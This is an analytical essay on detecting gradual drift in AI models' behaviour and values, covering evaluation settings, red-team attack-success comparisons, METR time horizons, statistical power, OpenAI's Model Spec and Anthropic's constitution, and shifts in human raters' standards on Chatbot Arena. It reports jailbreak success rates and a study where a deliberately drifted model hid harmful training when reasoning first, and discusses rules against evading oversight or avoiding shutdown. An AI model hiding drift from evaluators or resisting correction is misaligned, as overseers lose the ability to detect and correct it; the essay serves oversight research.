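Variation in a model's answers doesn't matter much for most purposes, because overseers want to know how often the model does something, and they can estimate that from answers that vary. Temperature zero is often the wrong setting for estimating this rate. Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of choosing a harmful option at each decision. At temperature zero it will always choose the more probable harmless option, so the measured rate will be zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a similar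 warning from Miller, who showed in a simple true-or-false example that moving to temperature zero changed the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate.

Other settings can hide a real change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) further trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its answers to test questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan therefore recommends testing both ways. The finding comes from one small model that was deliberately made to drift, but the problem matters in practice for comparisons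 over time because many older models answer at once and many newer ones reason first.

A limit that suited the old model may also distort the new one's results. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, allowed 2,048 tokens per answer. GPT-5.2 returned 86 empty answers, 85 of them after using the whole allowance. A careless scorer could easily have mistaken these for refusals.

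### Missing prompts and tools

Most people use a model through an app, which adds system prompts, safety filters and memory. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave the same prompts to four models through their apps and through their APIs. The apps were generally more sycophantic, but DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern in one test, in which they described a conflict from each side in turn and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 43 percent of cases in its app and 82.3 percent through the API. Someone who reruns a 2026 model through an API in 2031 may therefore get a poor idea of how the app behaved in 2026, unless the developer has also kept the prompts and software of that time.

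Tools are harder to preserve than prompts. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on a larger set of tasks and a different scaffold. When it ran the original tasks under both scaffolds, GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old one and 6.0 with the new. Of the five models it compared this way, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old scaffold, and the other three showed no significant difference. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, and METR left them out.

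Rerunning an earlier model is also harder when it uses a tool connected to the live internet. If a 2024 model searches the web in 2027, it will find pages from 2027, possibly including discussions of the test. A fair rerun would need a stored copy of the earlier web pages or a simulated environment.

### Old questions and new questions

Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer them from memory. This raises only the newer model's score, because the older one finished training before the test existed. Comparing the two scores can therefore show an improvement that hasn't occurred. Records of the old model aren't enough to correct this, but an overseer who can still run it can write new questions, keep them private and give them to both models. The new questions will still be biased against the older model if they refer to events after its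 training or require more text than it can read. The newer model may also be better at recognising that it is being tested, and new questions don't remove that advantage.

The format of the questions matters too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on moral dilemmas, each posed in many equivalent forms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, strongly favoured the word "no" and whichever option came last. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards the affirmative verdict even after Huang had balanced the wording, labels and order of the options. If an overseer gave both models the same yes-or-no test, some of the apparent change in their values would come from these biases. Huang avoided the problem by letting models state their decisions in their own words and having a second model classify them. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3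 percent of the classifications.

Human scorers may not apply the same standard each time, and old outputs kept as reference items can help check whether they do.

### What comparisons across generations have found

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from four developers on the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who try to make models misbehave, wrote the prompts to elicit help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts used text alone and half combined text with an image. Human annotators, who did not know which model had written an answer, rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, producing 82,256 ratings. Attack success is the share of attempts that got harmful content out of a model.

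| Older model → newer model | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The total for GPT combines two opposite changes. Attack success rose from 9 to 27 percent for prompts with images but fell from 30 to 26 percent for text-only prompts. Anyone testing only with text would have concluded that the newer model was slightly safer. Ford and colleagues also found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, which probably accounts for some of the increase in attack success. The drop in refusals may be partly welcome if the older models refused too much.

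The study used the same prompts for both generations of models but a different panel of judges. Seventeen people rated the first generation and twelve rated the second, and nobody rated the old answers again alongside the new ones. A stricter second panel could have produced some of the rise for GPT and Claude, but it could not easily explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved at the same time. The finding that the developers moved in different directions is therefore more secure than the size of any one change. Ford and colleagues have also put sample prompts and responses on GitHub, so future models may have been trained on them.

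METR tested earlier models again after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and revising or removing some of the old ones. On the original tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November 2023 version had one of 8.5 minutes, which looked like progress, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. On the new set, their time horizons were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's time horizon, by contrast, rose from 138 minutes on the original set to 214 on the new one.

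The estimated time horizons of old models fell and those of recent models rose, so the trend became steeper. METR had estimated that time horizons since 2023 were doubling every 165 days, and its new estimate was 131 days. If METR had tested only new models on the new tasks and kept the old scores for the others, it would have mixed two different measures. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revised trend is not simply a correction of the old one.

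METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others were too far from the frontier to affect the trend much. METR ran the new tasks on two models, including an early GPT-4, before their developer withdrew them.

Open weights let researchers go back further. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) applies one measure of values to models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5, and to successive versions of Qwen and Llama. In all three families, the values expressed by later models cluster more tightly than those of earlier ones. This might be the gradual narrowing that the shifting-baseline argument predicts, but early models also gave much less coherent answers, which would scatter their results whatever their values were.

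### Ten small steps or one large one

Reruns have a statistical advantage as well. Suppose a model does something bad in 3.0 percent of runs, and the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points with every release. After ten releases it will be 5.0 percent. To detect the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a reviewer needs approximately this many independent runs of each model:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

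The 1.96 comes from a 5 percent two-sided test, which raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time if nothing has changed. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real.

| Comparison | Rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| First model and its successor | 3.0% and 3.2% | about 120,000 |
| First model and the tenth release after it | 3.0% and 5.0% | about 1,500 |

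The difference is ten times as large in the second comparison. The number of runs needed falls with the square of the difference, so the reviewer needs about one-eightieth as many. The reduction is not quite a hundredfold because results vary more at a rate of 5 percent than at 3 percent. Detecting every step separately would take at least 1.3 million runs across the eleven models, while 3,000 runs are enough to compare the first and last.

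A reviewer who compared the first model with its successor, using 1,500 runs of each, would get a significant result only about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had changed. The reviewer could honestly report "no significant change" at nearly every release while the rate rose by two thirds. Comparing new models with an old one therefore reveals drift that comparisons with the immediate predecessor would miss, even if reviewers are careful and tolerate no deterioration.

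A developer that has run exactly the same test on every release can get the same answer by comparing the first and last scores in its records. It needs to rerun the earlier model when the test, scaffold or scoring has changed since the first release, or when nobody measured the behaviour then.

The figure of 1,500 assumes independent runs, but runs of the same question are not independent. If a reviewer asks 150 questions ten times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, the 1,500 runs provide only as much information as about 400 independent ones. Adding questions would help more than adding repetitions. Putting the same questions to both models recovers some of the lost precision, because differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel out.

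Kaplan also suggests an easy check, comparing two separate samples from the same frozen model. The difference should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something other than the weights is affecting the results. Kaplan argues that anyone who reports "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. For the reviewer with 1,500 runs per model, that would be nearly two percentage points, or about nine releases' worth of drift in this example.

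## Does a written specification fix the standard?

Comparing a new model with an old one shows how far the models have moved, but not whether they should have moved. In conservation, the past state is often itself the goal. People who want lynx back in Scotland can use the historical record to identify both what has gone and what to restore. No developer has a similar reason to restore the GPT-4 of March 2023. A 2027 model that behaves differently may be better or worse, and overseers need some standard other than the old model to tell which. A written specification is supposed to provide that standard. If it does, premise 6 of the shifting-baseline argument, that no standard exists apart from the models themselves, is false.

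### Which past to restore

The ecologists' goal is not entirely settled. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, examine the conflict over returning lynx and wolves to Scotland, where both have been absent for at least three hundred years. Someone whose baseline is the landscape that had these animals will probably think a hillside of sheep and deer is impoverished, while a farmer may think it is worth protecting. Choosing an even earlier baseline doesn't settle the argument. People have affected the British Isles for at least 40,000 years, and nobody can restore the straight-tusked elephants and two species of rhinoceros from the start of that period.

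Whitehead and Hare also describe research in Spain that found three visions of a landscape with wolves. One prioritized the wolves' freedom, another local livelihoods, and the third a fair sharing of costs and benefits. The first two predominated where wolves had died out, while the third was common where they had never left. These areas may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that losing a species can affect what people want as well as what they remember. A restoration ecologist with a perfect survey of Scotland in 1600 would still have to justify using that year as the target.

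An AI developer doesn't have to pick a baseline year, because it can write down what it wants now. Ford and colleagues, for example, found a drop in outright refusals. An overseer who treated the old model as the standard would count every lost refusal as damage, but one with a specification could separate the refusals the developer wanted to keep from those it considered excessive.

A dated specification also helps to distinguish intended change from drift. Suppose a model begins to take larger steps without asking the user. If the developer had already changed the specification to allow this, the change was intended, and critics can argue with the developer about the new rule. If the specification still forbids it, the model has drifted and the developer has a fault to fix. The difference is harder to see when the model changes first and the developer then rewrites the specification to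 match. The model will then comply fully, and readers can tell only from the dates that the behaviour changed before the standard did.

There is good reason not to let the model decide which changes to its values are improvements. People today regard the rejection of slavery as moral progress, and they judge it by the values they now hold. An AI system whose values had shifted over several rounds of training might also describe the shift as better moral reasoning, whether or not it was. Reviewers whose own standards had shifted might agree. A specification written before the shift gives them something to check against besides their current opinions. But a specification that nobody could revise would preserve its original mistakes, so some departures from it would be progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both revise their specifications.

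### How the two documents change

OpenAI gives each rule in its Model Spec one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a Root rule during a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a System rule. Developers who build on the model can override Developer rules, and users can override User rules with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a Guideline, as when a request for a realistic pirate implies permission to swear.

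According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of employees have contributed text. OpenAI also takes suggestions from the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some rules where respondents disagreed with the Spec. OpenAI's account of the process does not mention consulting the models, although patterns in their behaviour can prompt a revision.

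A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), counts eight versions between 8 May 2024 and 29 October 2026, or about one revision every four months. OpenAI keeps a public archive on GitHub of every released version from the second onwards. However, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) told readers not to expect a blog post for every update.

The Model Spec is therefore a series of fixed texts, but the way OpenAI writes them ties them to the models. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, so if the models drift, the next version starts from the drifted behaviour. OpenAI also treats training a model to behave inconsistently with the Spec as a serious bug, but it may fix the bug by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Both practices could let the standard follow the models, though they are sensible, since a distant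 ideal would be little use for testing current models and a rule may turn out to be bad. OpenAI's answer is that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit", which is true of changes to the wording.

Revisions also make it harder to compare how well models comply. OpenAI has scored its models over time against the Spec and believes the results show real, broad improvement, with a small effect from judging older models by newer policies. Suppose an old model followed 80 of the 100 rules in force at its release. If OpenAI then adds ten rules and the old model happens to follow two of them, it scores 82 out of 110, or about 75 percent, under the new text. A new model that follows 88 of the 110 scores 80 percent and looks about 5 points better, although each model followed 80 percent of the rules in force at its release. Scoring every model against both texts would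 separate real improvement from the effect of the revision.

Anthropic has revised its document less often but more drastically. It published the first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one of the main reasons was that Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) describes a shift from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Lawfare notes that Anthropic means the document to cover both current and future Claude models.

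Anthropic sought feedback on the constitution from Claude models and commits in the text to working with Claude on updates. But Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, to generate data and rank responses, so Claude's approval of it is partly a result of that training. Anthropic acknowledges this and does not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the text is right. Claude's disagreement would be more informative, since training on the text should make disagreement less likely.

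### One rule in successive versions

OpenAI's rules on what a model may do without asking have changed a good deal in under three years. In May 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* included defaults to be as helpful as possible "without overstepping" and to ask clarifying questions when necessary. Models then mostly answered questions, so overstepping would usually have meant writing something the user hadn't wanted.

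By September 2025, OpenAI had released an agent that could act in the world for its users, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce two new principles. The first is that the model should act within a scope of autonomy the user has agreed to, like a consultant whose contract lists the work to be done. This agreement can be explicit or implicit, and it covers actions, subgoals and costs. The second is that the model should control and communicate side effects by preferring reversible actions, causing as little disruption as it can, and disclosing anything irreversible.

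In the 18 August 2026 version, the principle on side effects had Root authority. On 29 October, OpenAI moved it down three levels to User, so users can now explicitly override it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the new text still requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what society generally accepts.

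In the same revision, OpenAI added a Root principle on supporting human oversight and correction. The model must cooperate when authorised people want to monitor, correct, replace or stop it, even if it is confident that they are wrong. It must not conceal relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly, and it must also support human control of future models. The August version had already barred the model from making shutdown avoidance a goal, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

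Whether OpenAI loosened its rules on autonomy depends on which earlier version is the baseline. Compared with the August text, the October text gives less protection against side effects and more against resistance to oversight. Compared with the February 2025 Spec, it is stricter on both, because OpenAI had not yet added its principles for agents in February. OpenAI (2025) called the top level Platform in the February text and renamed it Root in September, so a search for "Root" would find nothing comparable in the February text.

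The demotion may make little practical difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets it but reports that Anthropic's model Opus did not consider it a functional change, given what users could already authorise. Mowshowitz judges the new Spec similar to the old one overall, in philosophy and in practice.

The change was also easy to miss. OpenAI's release note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions only that the update "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects", though the changelog records the new level. Someone comparing the two full texts would have to find it among reorganised chapters, new names and many small edits. Mowshowitz used a specially made comparison document to compare them.

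Even then, readers may disagree about what kind of change they have found. OpenAI removed its sections on loving humanity and being curious when it retired its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Both sides can see in the archive exactly what OpenAI removed, a kind of record most ecologists lack, but they still have to judge whether the removal mattered.

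### The same words, applied differently

Comparing versions of a text can't reveal a change in how people read it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Whoever applies the rule has to decide, and a later reader may decide differently even if the wording stays the same.

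The rules on autonomy leave a lot open to interpretation. A model may act if the user has implicitly agreed, but what users implicitly agree to depends partly on what they have come to expect. In 2025, someone who asked an agent to plan a trip might have been alarmed to find that it had paid for the flights. If most agents pay for flights by 2028, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the same request implies permission to buy them. The model would be doing more on its own under the same rule. Some of this change is legitimate, because conventions affect what people mean. But a reviewer can't tell from the rule's wording how much of the change users wanted and how much they merely got used to.

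The limit on harm to others depends more directly on current norms. If the test is whether an effect exceeds what society generally accepts, the threshold will move whenever society's tolerance does. A specification with this rule therefore contains a shifting baseline. Replacing the norm with a list of forbidden effects would keep the threshold constant, but the list would soon be out of date and forbid some things that people had sensibly come to accept.

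Principles can also conflict. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) concedes that its overarching goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios" where they conflict. Its example is a user who wants help harming someone, where maximising helpfulness conflicts with minimising harm. The levels of authority resolve many such conflicts, and if two Root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. This doesn't resolve conflicts between rules of equal rank below Root level. Someone must also judge whether two Root principles really conflict, and what counts as inaction for an agent halfway through a task.

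Unforeseen cases are harder still, and both developers now rely on the model's judgement for them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* called for models that can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the constitution most coherent, given the text, Anthropic's explanations and its broader intentions. Detailed rules leave less room for interpretation but fail in unforeseen situations, as the 2023 constitution sometimes did. Principles work better in new situations because they leave more room for interpretation, but this also gives more room to a reader whose interpretation is drifting.

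Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says the aim is models that have good values but do not "legislate from the bench", an American complaint about judges who make law while claiming to interpret it. It also reports that compliance with specifications has improved as models have become more capable. But a compliance score depends on how a grader reads the specification. Like the overreach grades in the earlier example, it can therefore stay level while the model changes.

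A 2025 study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gives an idea of how much room current specifications leave for interpretation. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to favour one legitimate value over another, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored how strongly each response favoured each value and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

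This number alone doesn't show that any one text is ambiguous, because the developers have different specifications and some may have had none. It is also no guide to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. A more relevant test used five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same Spec. Cases where all five violated the Spec were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of problems in the text, such as contradictions and gaps, though a scenario may also be hard for a model to handle.

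The graders disagreed too. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's Spec. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.42. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means they agree about 71 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.71). They would give opposite verdicts on more than a quarter of the responses, despite reading the same text. If a developer replaced one of these graders with another, its compliance rate could change by several points even if neither the model nor the Spec had changed.

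Luxi He and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this situation with the law. Legal systems also work with ambiguous wording, but their institutions limit how people can interpret it. Higher courts review decisions in public, and judges follow canons, which are accepted rules for resolving doubtful wording. Luxi He and colleagues argue that training a model on written principles has no comparable protection, so different readings of a rule can produce inconsistent behaviour.

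All these measurements compare readers at about the same time. They show that a text leaves room for reinterpretation, but not that anyone's interpretation has moved steadily in one direction. Disagreements among graders could just as well average out over the years. The shifting-baseline argument works despite a specification only if something moves interpretations in the same direction, and growing familiarity with capable agents is the most likely candidate.

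### How the word "safety" widened

There is evidence that the meaning of at least one central word, "safety", has moved in one direction, though not the one the argument predicts. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that it has expanded. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to spread both to new kinds of harm and to milder ones. For instance, "bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by more powerful children against weaker ones, but came to include the behaviour of adults at work and single or unintentional acts.

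Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science, the engineering discipline that deals with hazards in systems such as aircraft and power stations. Under that definition, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI, "safety" has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They attribute much of this change to the technology, since a chatbot can affect people in ways that a signalling system can't.

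OpenAI's revisions fit the second part of this account. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and added a Root section meant to discourage emotional reliance on the model. These changes made the written standard stricter in this area. A model that encouraged a lonely user to depend on it may not have broken a specific rule in 2024, but it would now.

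A standard can widen without becoming firmer. Fearnley and Habli note that concept creep can draw attention to neglected suffering but can also trivialise severe cases, and they don't decide whether the expansion of "safety" is progress on balance. If a developer reported only a single safety score, improvements in tone could keep it steady while serious failures increased. Separate scores for each kind of harm, with the same definitions from year to year, would reveal the increase.

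Their argument also depends on choosing safety science as the baseline. They choose it because many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of it, because industrial standards use its definition, and because its practitioners broadly agree on what "safety" means, though they accept that other definitions exist within the field. But many people came to AI safety through worries about human extinction, and for them the term originally meant preventing extinction and was later extended to milder harms. Like the dispute over Scottish wolves, this one is partly about which past to start from. Even the safety science definition is not entirely fixed, because people judge whether a risk is "acceptable" partly by existing good practice.

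### Examples and rulings

Developers can answer the charge that their words are open to reinterpretation by showing how to apply them. OpenAI's Spec gives short examples of compliant and non-compliant responses, often to hard requests near a boundary. In one example from the October 2026 version, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, placing the order straight away is a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and flatly refusing is a violation because it gives that request too much weight. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding. A reader who knows this example has much less freedom to reinterpret respect for the user's choices than one who knows only the principle.

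OpenAI compares a specification and its examples to a written constitution and case law. A constitution can't anticipate every dispute, so courts rule on particular cases, and later courts reason from those rulings. Examples could play the same role for a specification. He et al. provide some evidence that clarification helps. They rewrote ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, and separately told the models judging compliance how to interpret the rules, much as legal canons guide courts. On 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations, both methods made the models' verdicts significantly more consistent.

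However, examples settle only the questions they are chosen to settle. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in the October Spec, several considerations all point to the same response. Such examples don't show which consideration should win when they conflict. OpenAI deliberately keeps the number of examples small and relies on broader tests for the rest. One published set, Model Spec Evals, is meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few representative scenarios each, partly to check whether models interpret the text as intended. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing specifications and listed eight open problems.

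Precedents can drift as well. A reviewer who lets an agent spend 20 dollars without asking may later cite that ruling to allow 30, and the next reviewer may cite the 30 to allow 45. This is predecessor comparison again, with rulings in place of models. It is a problem only if reviewers reason from the latest ruling and neglect the original. They can avoid this if the developer has kept the original case with its date and the reasons for the decision.

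A developer could also test its reviewers by giving them the facts of a 2025 case without the verdict, asking for a decision under the 2025 text, and comparing that decision with the original. If reviewers in 2028 regularly permitted what reviewers in 2025 had forbidden under the same words, the interpretation of the text would have changed. Published examples are poorly suited to this test, because staff may remember them and a model used as a judge may have learned the official answers in training. The developer would need to keep a set of decided cases private from the start.

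## Do people judge the same AI output the same way over time?

Something close to this test happened by accident on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. Visitors write a prompt and receive answers from two anonymous models. They vote for the better answer, a tie or both being bad, and only then learn which models wrote them. Many of the models stayed on the site unchanged for months, so visitors kept judging the same pairs without knowing it.

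In the November 2026 study that found people growing harsher, Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes in which both models were frozen (dated snapshots or published weights), excluding moving aliases such as "gemini-pro". This left 106 models in 2,231 pairings.

Arena voters make two kinds of judgment. A vote of "both are bad" is an absolute verdict, meaning the voter judges whether an output is good enough by a standard they have in mind. Choosing a winner is a relative verdict, because the voter only decides which of two outputs seen together is better.

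### Harsher verdicts, same ranking

Within the same pair of frozen models, the share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1 percent and rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters judged fourteen pairs at least fifty times in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. "Both are bad" became more common in all fourteen, and its overall share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. If the pairs were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all fourteen going up would be about 1 in 16,000. But some pairs share models and probably voters, so they are not independent.

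The ranking hardly moved in 2024, which accounts for 92 percent of the votes. The stronger model in a pair won about two thirds of the decisive votes (those that picked a winner), and its share showed no trend over those seven and a half months. The uncertainty range for the change runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. In early 2023, when there were few votes and few models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, then partly recovered. The finding that relative verdicts are stable therefore rests on the 2024 data.

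The share of all Arena votes that went to "both are bad" barely changed, from 19.4 percent in the first month to 20.6 percent in the last, even though the models improved greatly. A model drawn from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. The overall rejection rate stayed nearly flat because the voters' standards rose along with the models, so someone who watched only that rate would have missed both changes.

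### What a moving threshold does

Chen and colleagues describe each vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *a* and *b*, and has a threshold *r*, the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls short:

"both are bad" if max(*a*, *b*) < *r*

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10.

| Situation | First answer | Second answer | Threshold | Vote |
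|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 | 5 | First is better |
| The voter demands more | 6 | 4 | 7 | Both are bad |
| The voter notices more flaws | 4.5 | 3 | 5 | Both are bad |
| The answers get worse | 4.5 | 3 | 5 | Both are bad |

The first answer stays better than the second in every row, so a voter who had to choose between them would always choose the first. But three different changes lead to the same vote of "both are bad". Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier if their threshold rises or they scrutinize the answers more closely, because both are changes in the judge. They mainly had to rule out the change in the last row.

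A higher threshold alone doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Suppose 60 votes in 100 are decisive and the stronger model wins 40 of them. A higher threshold turns 12 of the 60 into "both are bad". If the stronger model would have won 8 of those 12, it keeps 32 of the remaining 48 and its share is still two thirds. If the weaker model would have won all 12, the stronger model's share rises to 83 percent. So the flat line in 2024 is a finding about people, and it fits the old idea in psychology that people can choose between two things side by side without remembering a standard. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, since careless voters would have pushed the stronger model's share towards half.

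### Prompts, servers and buttons

Harder questions in 2024 could explain only part of the trend. Adjusting for language, subject matter and difficulty reduced it only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month, and it was 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with a single question and answer. Arena's operators had used a language model to label the difficulty of every prompt by the same criteria, so a label meant the same thing in both years.

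These checks can't cover features that nobody labelled, so Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly such features would have to be related to the trend, compared with the labelled ones, to explain it away. They would have to be 36 times as strongly related under a conventional assumption about how much of the variation in votes could be due to prompts, but only 2.7 times under a more generous one.

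A developer may also serve the same weights with a new system prompt or a tighter limit on length. The log records the length of each answer, and only 8 of the 40 frozen models checked had kept a stable length. The trend was 1.16 points a month among pairs of those 8 models, 1.41 among dated snapshots from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 2.12 among models with open weights. The length check would miss a change that made answers worse without changing their length.

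Arena's programmers also changed the page's code 56 times during the study, eleven times substantially. The estimate is 1.03 points a month using only trends between consecutive changes, and 2.61 using only trends between the eleven substantial ones. Excluding the final week, when traffic surged, lowers the main estimate to 1.56.

Across 28 such variations, the trend was always positive, and it was statistically significant in all but one. It ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, so the direction is much more certain than the speed. Half the votes came from pairs that people had judged over about two months or less, so the long rise combines many short, overlapping ones. The few pairs that people had judged over at least six months had a slower trend of 1.10 points a month.

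### Old voters and new ones

A different crowd could produce harsher verdicts even if no individual changed. Chen and colleagues therefore followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. "Both are bad" votes from the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month. They also compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair more than a month apart and found a rise of 2.30 points a month, though from only 11,642 votes.

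Later newcomers were also harsher. In first recorded votes, the likelihood of "both are bad" rose 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023.

These two results closely resemble the ecologists' two kinds of forgetting, except that AI had improved while the fish had declined. The regulars updated what they considered normal, as a skipper with personal amnesia does. The newcomers took the state of AI at their arrival as their starting point, as a new generation of fishers does. But the data don't show that anyone forgot how good the older models had been. A voter might remember GPT-4's early answers well and no longer find them good enough.

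The way people judge the same output seems to change slowly. Arena chose which models each voter saw, so Chen and colleagues could test whether seeing two strong models made a voter's next verdict harsher, and they found that it did not. They interpret this to mean that people judge against a standard formed over long experience of AI in general, which one more good answer barely changes.

The study has several limits. The log contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can use it to check how people judged identical text on different dates. The identifiers come from network addresses, so an office may count as one voter and a person with a phone and a laptop as two. Arena's visitors are people who enjoy comparing chatbots, and the log doesn't record what other AI they had used. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line with time, so anything else that grew over those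 months could explain the result.

We also can't tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or looked more closely. The difference matters to an overseer because reviewers who notice more real flaws have become better at reviewing, while those who only expect more have changed the standard. Paying more attention doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers in two rounds paid more attention to references in the second, but they had no consistent way of checking them and tended to see answers with more sources as more credible.

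### Correcting old verdicts

If all the verdicts shift by the same amount, an overseer can re-anchor them by measuring the shift on models that haven't changed and subtracting it. Suppose the rejection rate for a set of frozen reference models rises from 15 to 23 percent in a year, while the rate for a model under review rises from 12 to 20 percent. The reference models did not change, so their 8-point rise comes from a change in the judges. Subtracting 8 points from the reviewed model's new rate leaves 12 percent, the same as before.

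Chen and colleagues tested this correction on the eighteen frozen models with the most data. Rejections had risen significantly for seventeen of them, so a developer tracking any one of these alone would have thought it was getting worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that from its results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works well on average but not perfectly for every model.

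Subtracting the shift seen in reference items assumes that a change of standard affects them and the new items equally. If a threshold moves from 5 to 7, only items between 5 and 7 get a new verdict. If the reference items were all excellent or all dreadful, their verdicts would stay the same, and the correction would be zero even though the standard had changed. Arena's pairs seem to have met the assumption, since the trend was 1.63 points a month for the weakest third and 1.75 for the strongest.

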